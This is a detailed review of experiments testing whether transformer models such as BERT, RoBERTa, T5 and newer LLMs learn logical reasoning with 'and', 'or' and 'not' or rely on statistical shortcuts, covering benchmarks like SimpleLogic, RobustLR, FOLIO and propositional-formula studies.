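Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of RP in which, for each number of rules, half of the problems are True. They generated 5.6 million problems and selected from those to keep the size of the data set and the mix of lengths. Deleting surplus problems from RP would have left only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, because so few of them were False, and long rulebooks would almost have disappeared from the data. The researchers balanced only rulebooks with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of RP. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about 56 million problems.

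| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy at depth 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 95.5 |
| RP | balanced RP | 88.3 |
| RP | LP | 57.3 |
| balanced RP | RP | 97.0 |
| balanced RP | balanced RP | 94.4 |
| balanced RP | LP | 68.1 |

The model trained on ordinary RP lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's use of the number of rules. Part of the loss is probably due to the balanced problems being somewhat harder, since the model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on them.

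The result on LP is better evidence. Balancing raised accuracy there from 57.3% to 68.1%, with the same network, wording and reasoning depths. In Enström and colleagues' repetition the gain was smaller, from 50.0% to 57.2%. With the proof-writing BART, balancing cut the share of wrong True answers on LP from 21.8% to 13.7% and barely changed the share of wrong False answers, as one would expect if the model had been relying on the number of rules.

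Accuracy of 68.1% is still poor. The obvious next step would be to remove more features, but the number of problems one has to generate then rises quickly. If a share p of the problems with some feature value are True, one has to generate about 0.5 / (1 − p) times as many as before to end up with the same number of problems, half of them False. Zhang and colleagues calculated this factor for one combination of feature values.

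| Problems considered | Share True | Data needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

At a multiple of 55.6, keeping 560,000 problems requires generating about 31 million. These figures are minimums, because other combinations of values may be even more lopsided. They also cover only three features, and Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless others, some too complicated for a person to describe.

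Other collections of logic problems have cues of their own. *LAMBADA* (2022), a paper on a method for reasoning backwards from the query, describes one in *ProofWriter*. In 9.2% of the problems that need at least one step, the conclusion of some rule is identical to the statement in question, and 98.9% of these problems are labelled "proved". *JustLogic* (2025), a newer benchmark, includes an audit of its own weaknesses, in which a simple procedure answers Uncertain if the query statement never occurs in the text and otherwise uses the form of the negation to choose between True and False. It scores 71.8% from the surface text alone and 79.6% with access to the generator's symbols, more than seven of the ten models tested. The human participants did better on the problems that this procedure gets wrong, so they were evidently not using it.

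### Shortcuts or too little depth?

The RP-trained model's errors on LP increase with depth, so another possible explanation is that BERT learned "and" correctly but made mistakes in long chains of deduction.

A lack of layers cannot be the whole reason, since the constructed BERT described earlier solves all these problems with the same number of layers. Training may still fail to make full use of them. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that the number of layers limits how many steps a transformer learns to carry out, and that running the same layers repeatedly raises this limit without adding parameters. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) found almost no benefit from more layers when problems were deeper than any in training. Networks with four and eight layers never differed by more than one percentage point, even at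 twice the trained depth. Neither paper used SimpleLogic, and the second is less relevant here because BERT had seen every tested depth in training.

A depth limit alone does not explain the SimpleLogic results. The LP-trained model answered 99.0% of LP problems correctly at depth 6, yet it failed on RP problems that need only two steps. Balancing the number of rules would also have made no difference if depth were the only obstacle. However, a depth limit is compatible with reliance on statistical features, because a network that can carry out only a few steps has to guess on longer chains, and statistical features let it guess well on familiar data.

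It is unclear whether a larger or different network would avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for T5, a transformer that generates text. Van den Broeck argues that a bigger transformer wouldn't help because accuracy is already at 99%, presumably meaning that a network which fits its training data almost perfectly has little left to learn from it. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and BERT and T5 are old models by now. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) used SimpleLogic to compare encoders such as BERT, which read the whole input at once, with decoder-only models, the type behind today's chatbots. Its tests changed the depth and vocabulary, using chains of up to 11 steps and words made of random characters, so they don't show whether the newer models stay accurate when the problems are sampled differently.

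The most informative retest changed how the model answers. Enström and colleagues trained BART in two ways, the first of which was to write the whole proof and then the answer. This did not help much. After training on LP, BART scored 80.6% on RP, compared with 75.0% for BERT when they repeated that experiment. After training on RP, it scored 75.2% on LP, compared with 84.7% for BERT.

In the second, BART produced only one step at a time. Given the rulebook and the facts proved so far, it had to name a rule that could be applied, or answer True or False if the proof was finished. An ordinary program then applied the rule, updated the facts and returned the new problem to BART. This system scored at least 99.8% overall for every pairing of training and test sampler.

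Naming a rule that applies tests "and" directly, because all of the rule's conditions must hold and rulebooks contain many rules for which only some do. BART named a rule with an unmet condition in at most 0.02% of proofs. It more often wrote a rule that was not in the rulebook (in up to 0.87% of proofs), usually by omitting a condition or replacing a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless". A transformer can therefore learn from examples when a rule with "and" applies, and can still recognize this when the problems are sampled differently.

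The comparison with BERT is not entirely fair, because splitting the proofs into steps produced almost four million training examples, each showing a correct next rule, while BERT had only the final label. Enström and colleagues think the extra data may explain part of the improvement. BART also only had to choose the next step, because the program kept track of the facts. Still, these results make it unlikely that BERT failed because "and" is hard to learn. The difficulty seems to be learning to combine many applications of "and" in one pass from final answers alone.

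A model that writes its steps without such a program can reach a correct label through incorrect steps. *LAMBADA* examined 50 cases in which a large language model had reached the right answer through written-out reasoning. It found that the three main reasons for incorrect proofs were a failure to understand conjunction, invented facts or rules, and invalid derivations.

### Contradictions in fragments of English

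SimpleLogic has no negation and includes "or" only implicitly. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, applied a similar test to sentences with "not", "no" and "non-". Their models had to decide whether a set of sentences is satisfiable, meaning that all of them can be true together. For example, "every artist is a beekeeper", "every beekeeper is a dentist" and "some artist is not a dentist" are unsatisfiable as a set. The task covers ordinary deduction, because a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true.

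Schlegel and colleagues defined five fragments of English, each with a fixed list of sentence patterns. For each fragment, they generated 60,000 random training problems of 15 to 30 sentences each, labeled them with an automated theorem prover, and trained three transformers, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra. The table gives average accuracy in percent. About half of the random problems were satisfiable, but the last two columns cover only unsatisfiable ones.

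| Example from the fragment | Random problems | Trained on mostly short proofs, tested on long ones | Trained on longer proofs, tested on short ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every non-artist is a beekeeper | 76 | 84 | 68 |
| Every artist chases some beekeeper | 93 | 74 | 61 |
| Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter | 94 | 70 | 33 |
| Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter | 80 | 42 | 61 |
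| No non-beekeeper bewitches any non-artist | 74 | 70 | 72 |

Scores on random problems are lowest for the three fragments that allow negation in the part of the sentence that works like the condition of a rule, as in "every non-artist". All five fragments allow a negated conclusion, such as "some artist is not a dentist". The scores do not follow the theoretical difficulty of the fragments. This pattern is only a hint that negated conditions are harder to learn, because the fragments also differ in other ways and Schlegel and colleagues did not set out to test this.

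The last two columns show how much the models depended on the kind of problem they were trained on. Too little depth could explain why models trained mostly on short proofs struggled with long ones. But models trained on longer proofs failed on short ones. In the third fragment, they recognised 99% of contradictions with long proofs but only 33% of those with short proofs. A system that had learned to look for contradictions would find the ones with short proofs easier.

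In another experiment, the researchers constructed problems by hiding a chain of a chosen length, such as the three sentences about artists above, among random sentences. They made a satisfiable version of each problem by reversing one link in the chain, so the two versions had no superficial differences. For the first fragment, models trained on random problems scored 65% on the constructed problems. RoBERTa, trained on constructed problems with chains of two to six links, scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten. It had apparently learned to follow chains, yet it scored only 54% on random problems from the same fragment. The constructed problems covered every type of contradiction that the fragment allows, so missing types cannot explain the drop. The other two transformers never learned the constructed problems.

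### Transfer from one collection to another

A broader version of the test moves a model between collections from different sources. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, trained 21 models on each of four collections: RuleTaker; a sample of balanced RP problems from SimpleLogic; and two that cover a wider range of logic, LogicNLI and the hand-written FOLIO. Most models came close to 100% on RuleTaker and scored between 90% and 94% on SimpleLogic. Size did not help on SimpleLogic. The large version of RoBERTa did slightly worse than the small one, and the two largest versions of DeBERTa stayed at 50%, which suggests that their training failed.

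Pirozelli and colleagues tested transfer by training the large RoBERTa on one collection of problems, freezing its parameters, and then training only a small new classifier on its final activations for another collection. If RoBERTa had learned to deduce, the classifier should have been able to get the answers from those activations. With a RoBERTa trained on RuleTaker, the classifier scored 62.9% on SimpleLogic, barely above the 61.2% it scored with a RoBERTa that had no training in logic. With a RoBERTa trained on SimpleLogic, it scored 51.0% on RuleTaker, which is chance level. The best transfer was from LogicNLI to RuleTaker, at 69.4%.

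Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned features of each collection. Their results are weaker evidence for this than the change from RP to LP, because the collections also differ in wording, length and operators. A model could have learned to deduce from sentences in one format but be unable to read another.

Pirozelli and colleagues also trained a classifier on each of RoBERTa's layers. In the lower and middle layers, accuracy stayed close to that of the model without training in logic, and it rose steeply only in the last few. Since earlier research had found that the last layers hold mostly task-specific information, they take this as further evidence against a general ability. SimpleLogic was the only dataset on which accuracy also rose in the first layers, perhaps because those layers contain shallow features such as the number of premises.

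A model that deduces properly might also show a late rise. The classifiers read only the activations at the first position of the text, where RoBERTa collects its answer. The model could work out intermediate conclusions at the positions of the individual rules and bring the result to the first position at the end. To distinguish this from a shortcut, researchers would have to look for the intermediate conclusions and change them to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

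## Tests that change one operator at a time

A new sampler changes a rulebook's length, facts and proofs at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show which word the model handled wrongly. Contrast sets test this more directly. Each is a group of near-identical problems that differ by one meaningful edit, such as an added "and kind". *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) includes contrast sets for "and", "or" and "not", along with a second kind of test that rewrites rules without changing their meaning.

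### Training sets and edits

The rulebooks in RobustLR describe people by adjectives and family relations, and queries can be True, False or Unknown. "Or" occurs in conditions but never in conclusions, so no problem requires proof by cases.

The four training sets contain 50,000 problems each. One uses only "not", another uses "and" and "not", a third uses "or" and "not", and the last uses all three operators. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and several sizes of T5 on each set separately. The models scored close to the maximum of 1.00 on new problems generated the same way as their training data.

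To make a contrast set, the researchers take a rulebook that settles the query, pick a rule that the proof uses, and add to its condition a statement that occurs nowhere else in the rulebook. They also vary the facts and sometimes negate the conclusion. The conjunction set has seven versions of each rulebook. The table below shows them for the query "Anna is quiet". The last column gives the answers of a model that ignores the added condition.

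| Rule | Facts | Right answer | Answer if the model ignores "and kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anna is tall, she is quiet | tall | True | True |
| If Anna is tall and kind, she is quiet | tall | Unknown | True |
| If Anna is tall and kind, she is quiet | tall, kind | True | True |
| If Anna is tall and kind, she is quiet | tall, not kind | Unknown | True |
| If Anna is tall and kind, she is not quiet | tall | Unknown | False |
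| If Anna is tall and kind, she is not quiet | tall, kind | False | False |
| If Anna is tall and kind, she is not quiet | tall, not kind | Unknown | False |

The disjunction set uses "tall or kind" instead. The rule applies if Anna is tall, whether or not she is kind, and the answer is Unknown only where the facts state that she is neither. The negation set has four versions, all with the fact "Anna is tall", which put "not" in the rule's conclusion, its condition, both or neither. With the rule "If Anna is not tall, she is quiet", the answer is Unknown.

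### Scores on the contrast sets

On average, RoBERTa scored 0.47 on the contrast sets and T5-Large scored 0.46. Larger versions of T5 did somewhat better. The version with 3 billion parameters (T5-3B) scored 0.58 and the one with 11 billion scored 0.61. People scored 0.88, but this figure is approximate because it comes from three computer science graduates who labelled 30 problems from each set.

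These scores are weighted F1, which is harder to interpret than accuracy. For each label, precision is how often the model is right when it gives that label, and recall is how often the model gives that label when it is the right answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, weighting each by how often that label is the right answer.

The scores below for two simple strategies come from applying the metric to the lists of edits, and are not results that Sanyal and colleagues report. In the conjunction table, a model that always answers Unknown is right four times out of seven. Its precision for Unknown is 4/7 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Its F1 for the other two labels is 0, so its weighted score is 4/7 of 0.73, or 0.42. A model that ignores the added condition has an F1 of 0.67 for True, 0.5 for False and 0 for Unknown,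 and a weighted score of 0.26. An appendix has a mirrored table in which the original query is False. This swaps True and False but leaves the counts unchanged, so both weighted scores stay the same.

RoBERTa, trained on all three operators, scored 0.44 on the conjunction set, barely better than it would have scored by always answering Unknown.

| Strategy | Conjunction set | Disjunction set | Negation set |
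|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer Unknown | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Accept the conclusion of every rule | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Answer Unknown whenever the rule was edited | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Swap the meanings of "and" and "or" | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Ignore the added condition | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that a model that skips the words "or kind" gets every problem in the disjunction set right, because the set has no version in which Anna is kind but not known to be tall. The set can detect a model that reads "or" as "and", but a perfect score would not show that the model treats either condition as sufficient.

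In the first version of the paper, Sanyal and colleagues also trained a control network with RoBERTa's design but no pretraining. It scored 0.42 on conjunction and 0.13 on disjunction, and they concluded that knowledge from pretraining is crucial. But a network that always answered Unknown would get exactly these scores, so the control network probably learned nothing about the task.

### Accepting rules too easily

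The pretrained models made a different mistake. On the conjunction set, they usually answered True or False when the rulebook supported neither and the right answer was Unknown. RoBERTa trained on all three operators scored 0.89 on problems whose right answer was True and 0.88 where it was False, but only 0.28 where it was Unknown. The corresponding scores for T5-Large were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.13.

The scores for each type of edit are consistent with this. The table omits unedited problems because RoBERTa and T5-Large scored 1.00 on them and T5-3B scored at least 0.93. The last row is again a calculation.

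| Model and operators in training | "And" added | "And" and "not" added | "Or" added | "Or" and "not" added | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, "not" | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa, "and" and "not" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa, "or" and "not" | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa, all three | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| T5-Large, all three | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
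| T5-3B, all three | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Accepting every rule | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

T5-Large's scores are close to the last row in most columns, and RoBERTa's are fairly close. RoBERTa scored highest on added "and", at 0.50, when it was trained on "and" without "or". The score fell to 0.41 when the training data also contained "or", which would be expected if training on "or" makes a model more likely to accept a rule when only one condition holds.

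The training data help explain why models with near-perfect scores on familiar problems fail here. Sanyal and colleagues used a variant of label-priority sampling that, according to their published algorithm, builds each rule from conditions with the same label as its conclusion, either provable or not. The conditions in a two-condition rule are therefore both provable or both unprovable. "Tall and kind" and "tall or kind" give the same result in either case, so the training problems never distinguish "and" from "or".

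Within each rulebook, the algorithm also uses each statement in only one form, either "tall" or "not tall". A model could solve all the training problems by ignoring "not" and accepting a rule as soon as any adjective in its condition appears among the known facts. On the contrast sets, a model using this shortcut would accept every rule.

The low scores are therefore poor evidence that transformers cannot learn these operators from examples, because the training examples fit more than one meaning of the operators. The scores do show that whatever the models knew about "and" from pretraining was not enough for them to choose the right meaning. A fairer test of learning would include training examples in which only one of a rule's two conditions holds.

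### Is negation the hardest operator?

Sanyal and colleagues concluded that negation is the hardest operator for the models. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they said the same of disjunction. In that version, RoBERTa scored 0.83 on the conjunction set and 0.60 on the disjunction set after training on all three operators. In the final version, conjunction has the lower score, with 0.41 for an added "and" and 0.81 for an added "or".

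The two versions used different data, and for the final one the researchers filtered out several statistical features that might give away the label. But the reversal probably also depends on what a model does with a rule it cannot interpret. The first version included a RoBERTa trained on problems without operators. It scored 0.61 on conjunction and 0.36 on disjunction, close to the 0.65 and 0.36 for answering Unknown whenever the rule was edited. Answering this way makes "or" look hard, because an added "or" usually leaves the answer unchanged. The models in the final version accepted too many rules, which makes "and" look hard. If training does not determine what an operator means, a model may learn either behavior.

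The low scores on negation have a similar explanation. Half the problems in the negation set are labelled Unknown, compared with two sevenths of those in the disjunction set. When Sanyal and colleagues removed the Unknown problems, RoBERTa scored 0.90 on negation, 0.83 on conjunction and 0.77 on disjunction, so negation became the easiest of the three. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was recognising what cannot be proved.

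But removing Unknown also makes the negation set much easier. It removes every problem with "not" in the condition, leaving only "if Anna is tall, she is quiet" and "if Anna is tall, she is not quiet". A model can tell these apart by checking whether "not" is in the conclusion.

The results with all three labels suggest that negated conclusions also cause some trouble. RoBERTa trained on all operators scored 0.76 on the True and False problems in the negation set, compared with about 0.9 on those in the other two sets. Half of these negation problems are unedited, and RoBERTa got all the unedited ones right, so it must have failed on about half of the problems with a negated conclusion.

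The negation set also has no problem in which a negated condition is satisfied, such as the rule "if Anna is not tall, she is quiet" with the fact "Anna is not tall", so a model that never applied such a rule would lose no points. The set is good at catching models that overlook "not", but a high score would not show that a model can use a negated condition.

### Rewriting rules without changing their meaning

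The other half of RobustLR tests whether a model gives the same answer when rules are replaced by equivalent ones. One set merges "if Anna is tall, she is quiet" and "if Anna is tall, she is calm" into "if Anna is tall, she is quiet and calm". Another merges two rules for the same conclusion into one rule with "or" in its condition. Logicians call these equivalences distributive laws. After training on all three operators, RoBERTa scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on both sets.

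In a third set, the researchers rewrote every rule in the rulebook by contraposition, which turns "if Anna is tall, she is quiet" into "if Anna is not quiet, she is not tall". RoBERTa scored 0.73 on problems labelled False, 0.75 on those labelled True and 0.90 on those labelled Unknown.

These scores overstate how well the models handle the rewritten problems, because Sanyal and colleagues score each original problem together with its rewritten version. A model that solves every original and fails every rewrite still gets 0.67. RoBERTa evidently failed most of the rewritten problems that had a definite answer, and so did T5-3B, which scored 0.70 and 0.69. The high score on Unknown doesn't show understanding either, because after contraposition no rule has "Anna is quiet" as its conclusion, and a model that cannot use the new rule will answer Unknown by default.

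It is doubtful whether a failure on contraposition counts against a model. Forward chaining never applies a rule backwards, so a model that had learned it perfectly would also answer Unknown here. Forward chaining also solves all the training problems, so they give no practice in reasoning backwards.

Contraposition is valid in classical logic but not under negation as failure. Given the fact "Anna is tall" and the original rule, "If someone is tall then they are quiet", "Anna is quiet" is True. With the rewritten rule, "If someone is not quiet then they are not tall", "Anna is quiet" can't be proved, so "Anna is not quiet" holds under negation as failure. It then follows that Anna is not tall, which contradicts the fact. A model trained on negation as failure should not treat the two rules as interchangeable.

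### Deleted rules and contradictions

In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2025) combined equivalent rewrites with two stronger changes, deleting a rule and adding a contradiction. They fine-tuned BERT and two small chatbot-style models, Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion), on 80 rulebooks. Each rulebook began with a fact such as "Anne is green or blue". Either colour made Anne cold, and further rules then made her rough, young and nice. Each rulebook had four queries, one for each of these conclusions.

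| Change to the rulebook | Accuracy of all three models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| A redundant rule deleted | 100 |
| An essential rule deleted | 25 |
| A contradictory fact added | 0 |
| Rules rewritten by one or several laws of logic | 100 |

Bao and Fu concluded that the models recognise equivalent rules but continue a chain of inference even when a link is missing or the facts conflict, a tendency they call "logic inertia".

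A simpler explanation is that the models always answered True. In Bao and Fu's printed example, all four answers are True, and they stay True when a redundant rule is deleted or a rule is rewritten in an equivalent form. Deleting the rule that leads from cold to rough makes three of the four answers False, so always answering True would score 25%. Bao and Fu label every query False after a contradiction, so the same strategy would score 0%. A later version of the study lists some False labels among the unedited problems, so this may not explain all the results. But the possibility makes the perfect scores on rewritten rules weak evidence of logical understanding. The researchers also made most of the test variants from rulebooks they had used for training.

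The results vary more in the later version. Qwen2 scored 64.5% when two to five laws were applied at once, while BERT and TinyLlama stayed above 99%.

The 0% score on contradictions has little to do with the operators. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so both "Anne is cold" and "Anne is not cold" follow from such a rulebook. Bao and Fu instead chose the convention that reasoning should halt and every query should count as False. Models that saw no contradictions in training could not have learned this convention. When the researchers trained Qwen2 to check for contradictions first, it scored 70.5% on contradictory rulebooks and 75.3% on those missing an essential rule.

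### Single edits and newer models

More recent models have no fixed logic training set, so researchers edit existing benchmarks instead. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) started from FOLIO, a benchmark of hand-written problems with translations into logical notation. A program changed one operator in the notation by replacing "or" with "and", swapping inclusive and exclusive "or", or deleting "not". A theorem prover computed the new answer, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, adjusted the English sentence to match.

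The seven models tested had 1 to 27 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. All of them wrote out their reasoning. When the edit left the right answer unchanged, accuracy rose or fell by less than 6 points. When the edit changed the answer, six of the seven models lost between 16 and 29 points, and Phi-4-mini lost about 5. The drop was statistically significant for four models. Both kinds of edit reworded the sentences in the same way, so awkward English is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

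After such an edit, between 16% and 42% of each model's answers were still the original ones. Thatikonda and colleagues suspect that the models partly relied on patterns from familiar questions. FOLIO has been public since 2022, so its answers may well have been in the models' training data. But a model that overlooked the changed operator would also repeat the old answer, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right. The sample was also small, as the reported percentages fit a total of only 69 edited problems.

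A model's accuracy can stay about the same even when its individual answers change. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 81.2% on the original FOLIO problems and 82.1% after one edit that preserved the correct answer. Among the problems that had such an edit, the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16%.

*JustLogic* tests the effect of "and" while controlling for length. The researchers generated 350 problems in three matched versions: the original, one padded with irrelevant sentences, and one as long as the padded version in which some rules had two conditions joined by "and". Six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored on average 1.0 point lower with "and" than with padding, a difference small enough to be chance. So "and" adds almost no difficulty when both conditions hold. But the rulebooks always supplied both conditions, so a model that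 read "and" as "or" would have done equally well.

Results on Unknown queries in *JustLogic*, which labels them Uncertain, are very different from those in RobustLR. GPT-5.5 was right on 95.6% of the Uncertain queries, compared with 86.9% of the True ones and 83.2% of the False ones, and all ten models did best on Uncertain. The statement in an Uncertain query usually does not occur in the text. In RobustLR, a rule does lead to the query, but one of its conditions is missing or contradicted, so only RobustLR's Unknown queries test whether a model knows when "and" is satisfied.

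*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) gives a related ranking of the operators, based on multiple-choice questions with compound answers such as "A and B" or "neither A nor B". Models did best on "and", worse on "or" and very badly on negated combinations. The questions draw on common sense rather than stated rules, so a wrong answer might come from a factual error rather than a logical one.

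### Equivalent rules and newer models

Researchers have also repeated the rewriting test with stronger models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, generated multi-step problems and rewrote their rules using three laws:

- Material implication turns "if Anna is tall, she is quiet" into "Anna is not tall or she is quiet".
- Double negation puts two cancelling negations in front of a statement.
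- De Morgan's laws turn "not (tall and kind)" into "not tall or not kind".

In the hardest version, each step of the proof used a randomly chosen law. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, and OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers. When Liu and colleagues reran the original problems to measure random variation, only 2.6% of Qwen3-Next-80B's answers differed between runs, so chance explains little of the effect. Listing the laws in the prompt hardly helped. It raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

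Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail to recognise equivalence, rather than simply facing harder problems. They compared two rewritten versions and found that o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%, so the two versions were about equally hard for o3. But both could still have been harder than the original and caused more errors, which happened to fall on different problems. Material implication, in particular, turns a rule that forward chaining can apply into an "or" statement, which requires the solver to eliminate one alternative to get the other.

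On shorter problems, the best models handle rewrites much better. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions with four variants each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and the fact that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive variant changes the rule to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model answered both the original and the variant correctly. The last column gives the percentage of questions for which the model answered the original and all four variants correctly.

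| Model | Contraposition | Double negation | Passive voice | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
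| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

The passive voice is a control because it changes the wording but not the logic. For GPT-5.4-mini without extra reasoning, contraposition was 26 points harder than the passive. For o4-mini, the gap was about 1 point. The rewrites that RoBERTa and T5 failed on are therefore not difficult for every transformer, at least in problems this short. A model can also answer some of the questions without deduction because they concern familiar facts, such as whether cats are mammals.

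When GPT-5.4 reasoned more, the share of questions it got right in all five versions rose from 50% to 94% for stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% for "all" and "some". At high effort, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times across the 250 versions of the "all" and "some" questions, and that answer was wrong every time. In RobustLR, RoBERTa and T5 made the opposite error, giving definite answers that the rulebook did not support.

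## Training experiments that hold back a combination of operators

RoBERTa and T5 failed on RobustLR's edited rules partly because their training problems never distinguished "and" from "or". Another kind of experiment avoids this problem by using training data that determine what each operator means. The researchers withhold only one way of combining two operators, then test the model on it.

"Not" reverses the truth value of whatever comes after it. A model that has learned this and the meaning of "or" needs no training examples of "not (a or b)". If it handles "not a" and "a or b" but fails on "not (a or b)", it has probably learned "not" separately for each kind of expression that can follow it.

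Researchers have to train a network from scratch, because a pretrained model's training data almost certainly included every common combination of operators. In practice, they have used small networks and artificial problems.

### Finding values that make a formula true

Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained small transformers to take a formula and output a list of truth values that makes it true. For "(not a) and (b or c)", one correct output is "a false, b true", which can leave out c because the formula is then true whether c is true or false. Any assignment that makes the formula true counts as correct.

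The formulas have 5 to 35 symbols and use up to five letters. Besides "not", "and" and "or", they contain "xor" (one or the other but not both) and "iff" (both or neither). They have no rules to chain, so reasoning depth cannot explain a failure.

The formulas came from an existing collection of one million, in which the part to the right of the main operator averaged 14 symbols and the part to the left averaged six. A transformer trained on these formulas scored 94.5% on new ones of the same kind but 56.6% on their mirror images, although "a and b" means the same as "b and a" and order doesn't matter for the other two-part operators either. Langedijk and colleagues removed the imbalance by swapping the two parts at random. A transformer trained on the rebalanced formulas scored about 94.5% on both the original formulas and their mirror images.

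That transformer did not just memorise answers, since it was about as accurate on new formulas as on its training formulas. But many of the formulas are easy, because on average half of all complete assignments satisfy a formula, and a model can solve a formula whose main operator is "or" while ignoring one side of the "or".

The researchers therefore also used templates to build a test of 8,301 shorter formulas. The model can solve some of these only by handling the held-back combination. For example, the second half of "(not (a xor c)) or (e and not e)" can never be true, so the model has to satisfy the first. Guessing scores 26% on this test, and every model trained on all combinations scored at least 97.5%.

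### Seven missing combinations

Langedijk and colleagues made seven alternative training sets, each lacking one combination.

| Missing combination | Share of original formulas containing it (%) | How the researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" applied to "and" | 41 | Rewrote "not (a and b)" as "(not a) or (not b)" |
| "Not" applied to "or" | 41 | Rewrote "not (a or b)" as "(not a) and (not b)" |
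| "Not" applied to "xor" | 25 | Rewrote "not (a xor b)" as "a iff b" |
| "Not" applied to the letter b | 47 | Deleted the formulas |
| "And" with a negated left part | 52 | Swapped the parts, or rewrote "(not a) and (not b)" as "not (a or b)" |
| "And" applied to "xor" | 26 | Deleted the formulas |
| "Iff" applied to a negated part | 49 | Deleted the formulas |

The first two rewrites are De Morgan's laws. A rewritten formula has the same satisfying assignments as the original, so the researchers could keep the correct answers and the size of the training set unchanged. If the model fails on the held-out formulas, longer or more complicated answers can't explain the failure, because only the form of the input differs from what the model has practised.

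The transformers handled four of the seven combinations missing from their training data almost as well as models that had seen them. These four were "not" applied to b, after training with "not" on only the other four letters, "and" before a negated part, "and" before "xor", and "iff" before a negated part. Accuracy on the missing combination dropped sharply when it was "not" before "and", "or" or "xor".

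The models did worse only on the missing combination. On formulas without it, they were as accurate as fully trained models and disagreed with a fully trained model in at most 18% of cases. Two fully trained models that differ only in their random starting values disagree about as often, in 17% of cases. A model trained without "not (a or b)" had therefore learned "or" as well as any other model, and it could use "not" elsewhere.

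### Other ways of reading the formula

An ordinary transformer receives each symbol's position in the sequence. Langedijk and colleagues compared this with three alternatives that might make the structure of a formula easier to learn. The first gives the transformer each symbol's position in the formula's tree, such as "left part of the right part". The second replaces the half of the network that reads the formula with a graph network, in which each symbol exchanges information only with the symbols directly above and below it in the tree. The third replaces that same half with an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

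All three were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary transformer when no combination was held back (91.0%, 87.0% and 89.7%, against 94.1%), but they generally did better on the negations that were held back. The table shows the answers that models trained without each combination gave for some of the simplest formulas. The last column shows whether each answer would have been right if the formula had no "not".

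| Formula | Model | Answer | Correct? | Correct without "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (a or b) | Transformer with tree positions | a true, b false | No | Yes |
| not (e or c) | Graph network | c true | No | Yes |
| not (e or c) | LSTM | e false | No | No |
| not (e and b) | Ordinary transformer | both true | No | Yes |
| not (e and b) | Transformer with tree positions, LSTM | b false, e true | Yes | No |
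| not (e and b) | Graph network | both false | Yes | No |
| not (a xor b) | Both transformers | a true, b false | No | Yes |
| not (a xor b) | Graph network, LSTM | both true | Yes | No |

No design solved "not (a or b)" without having seen the combination in training. It is the hardest of the three to get right by chance, because only one of the four complete assignments satisfies it, compared with three for "not (a and b)" and two for "not (a xor b)". The ordinary transformer answered "not (e and b)" by making both e and b true, which is the only complete assignment that is wrong.

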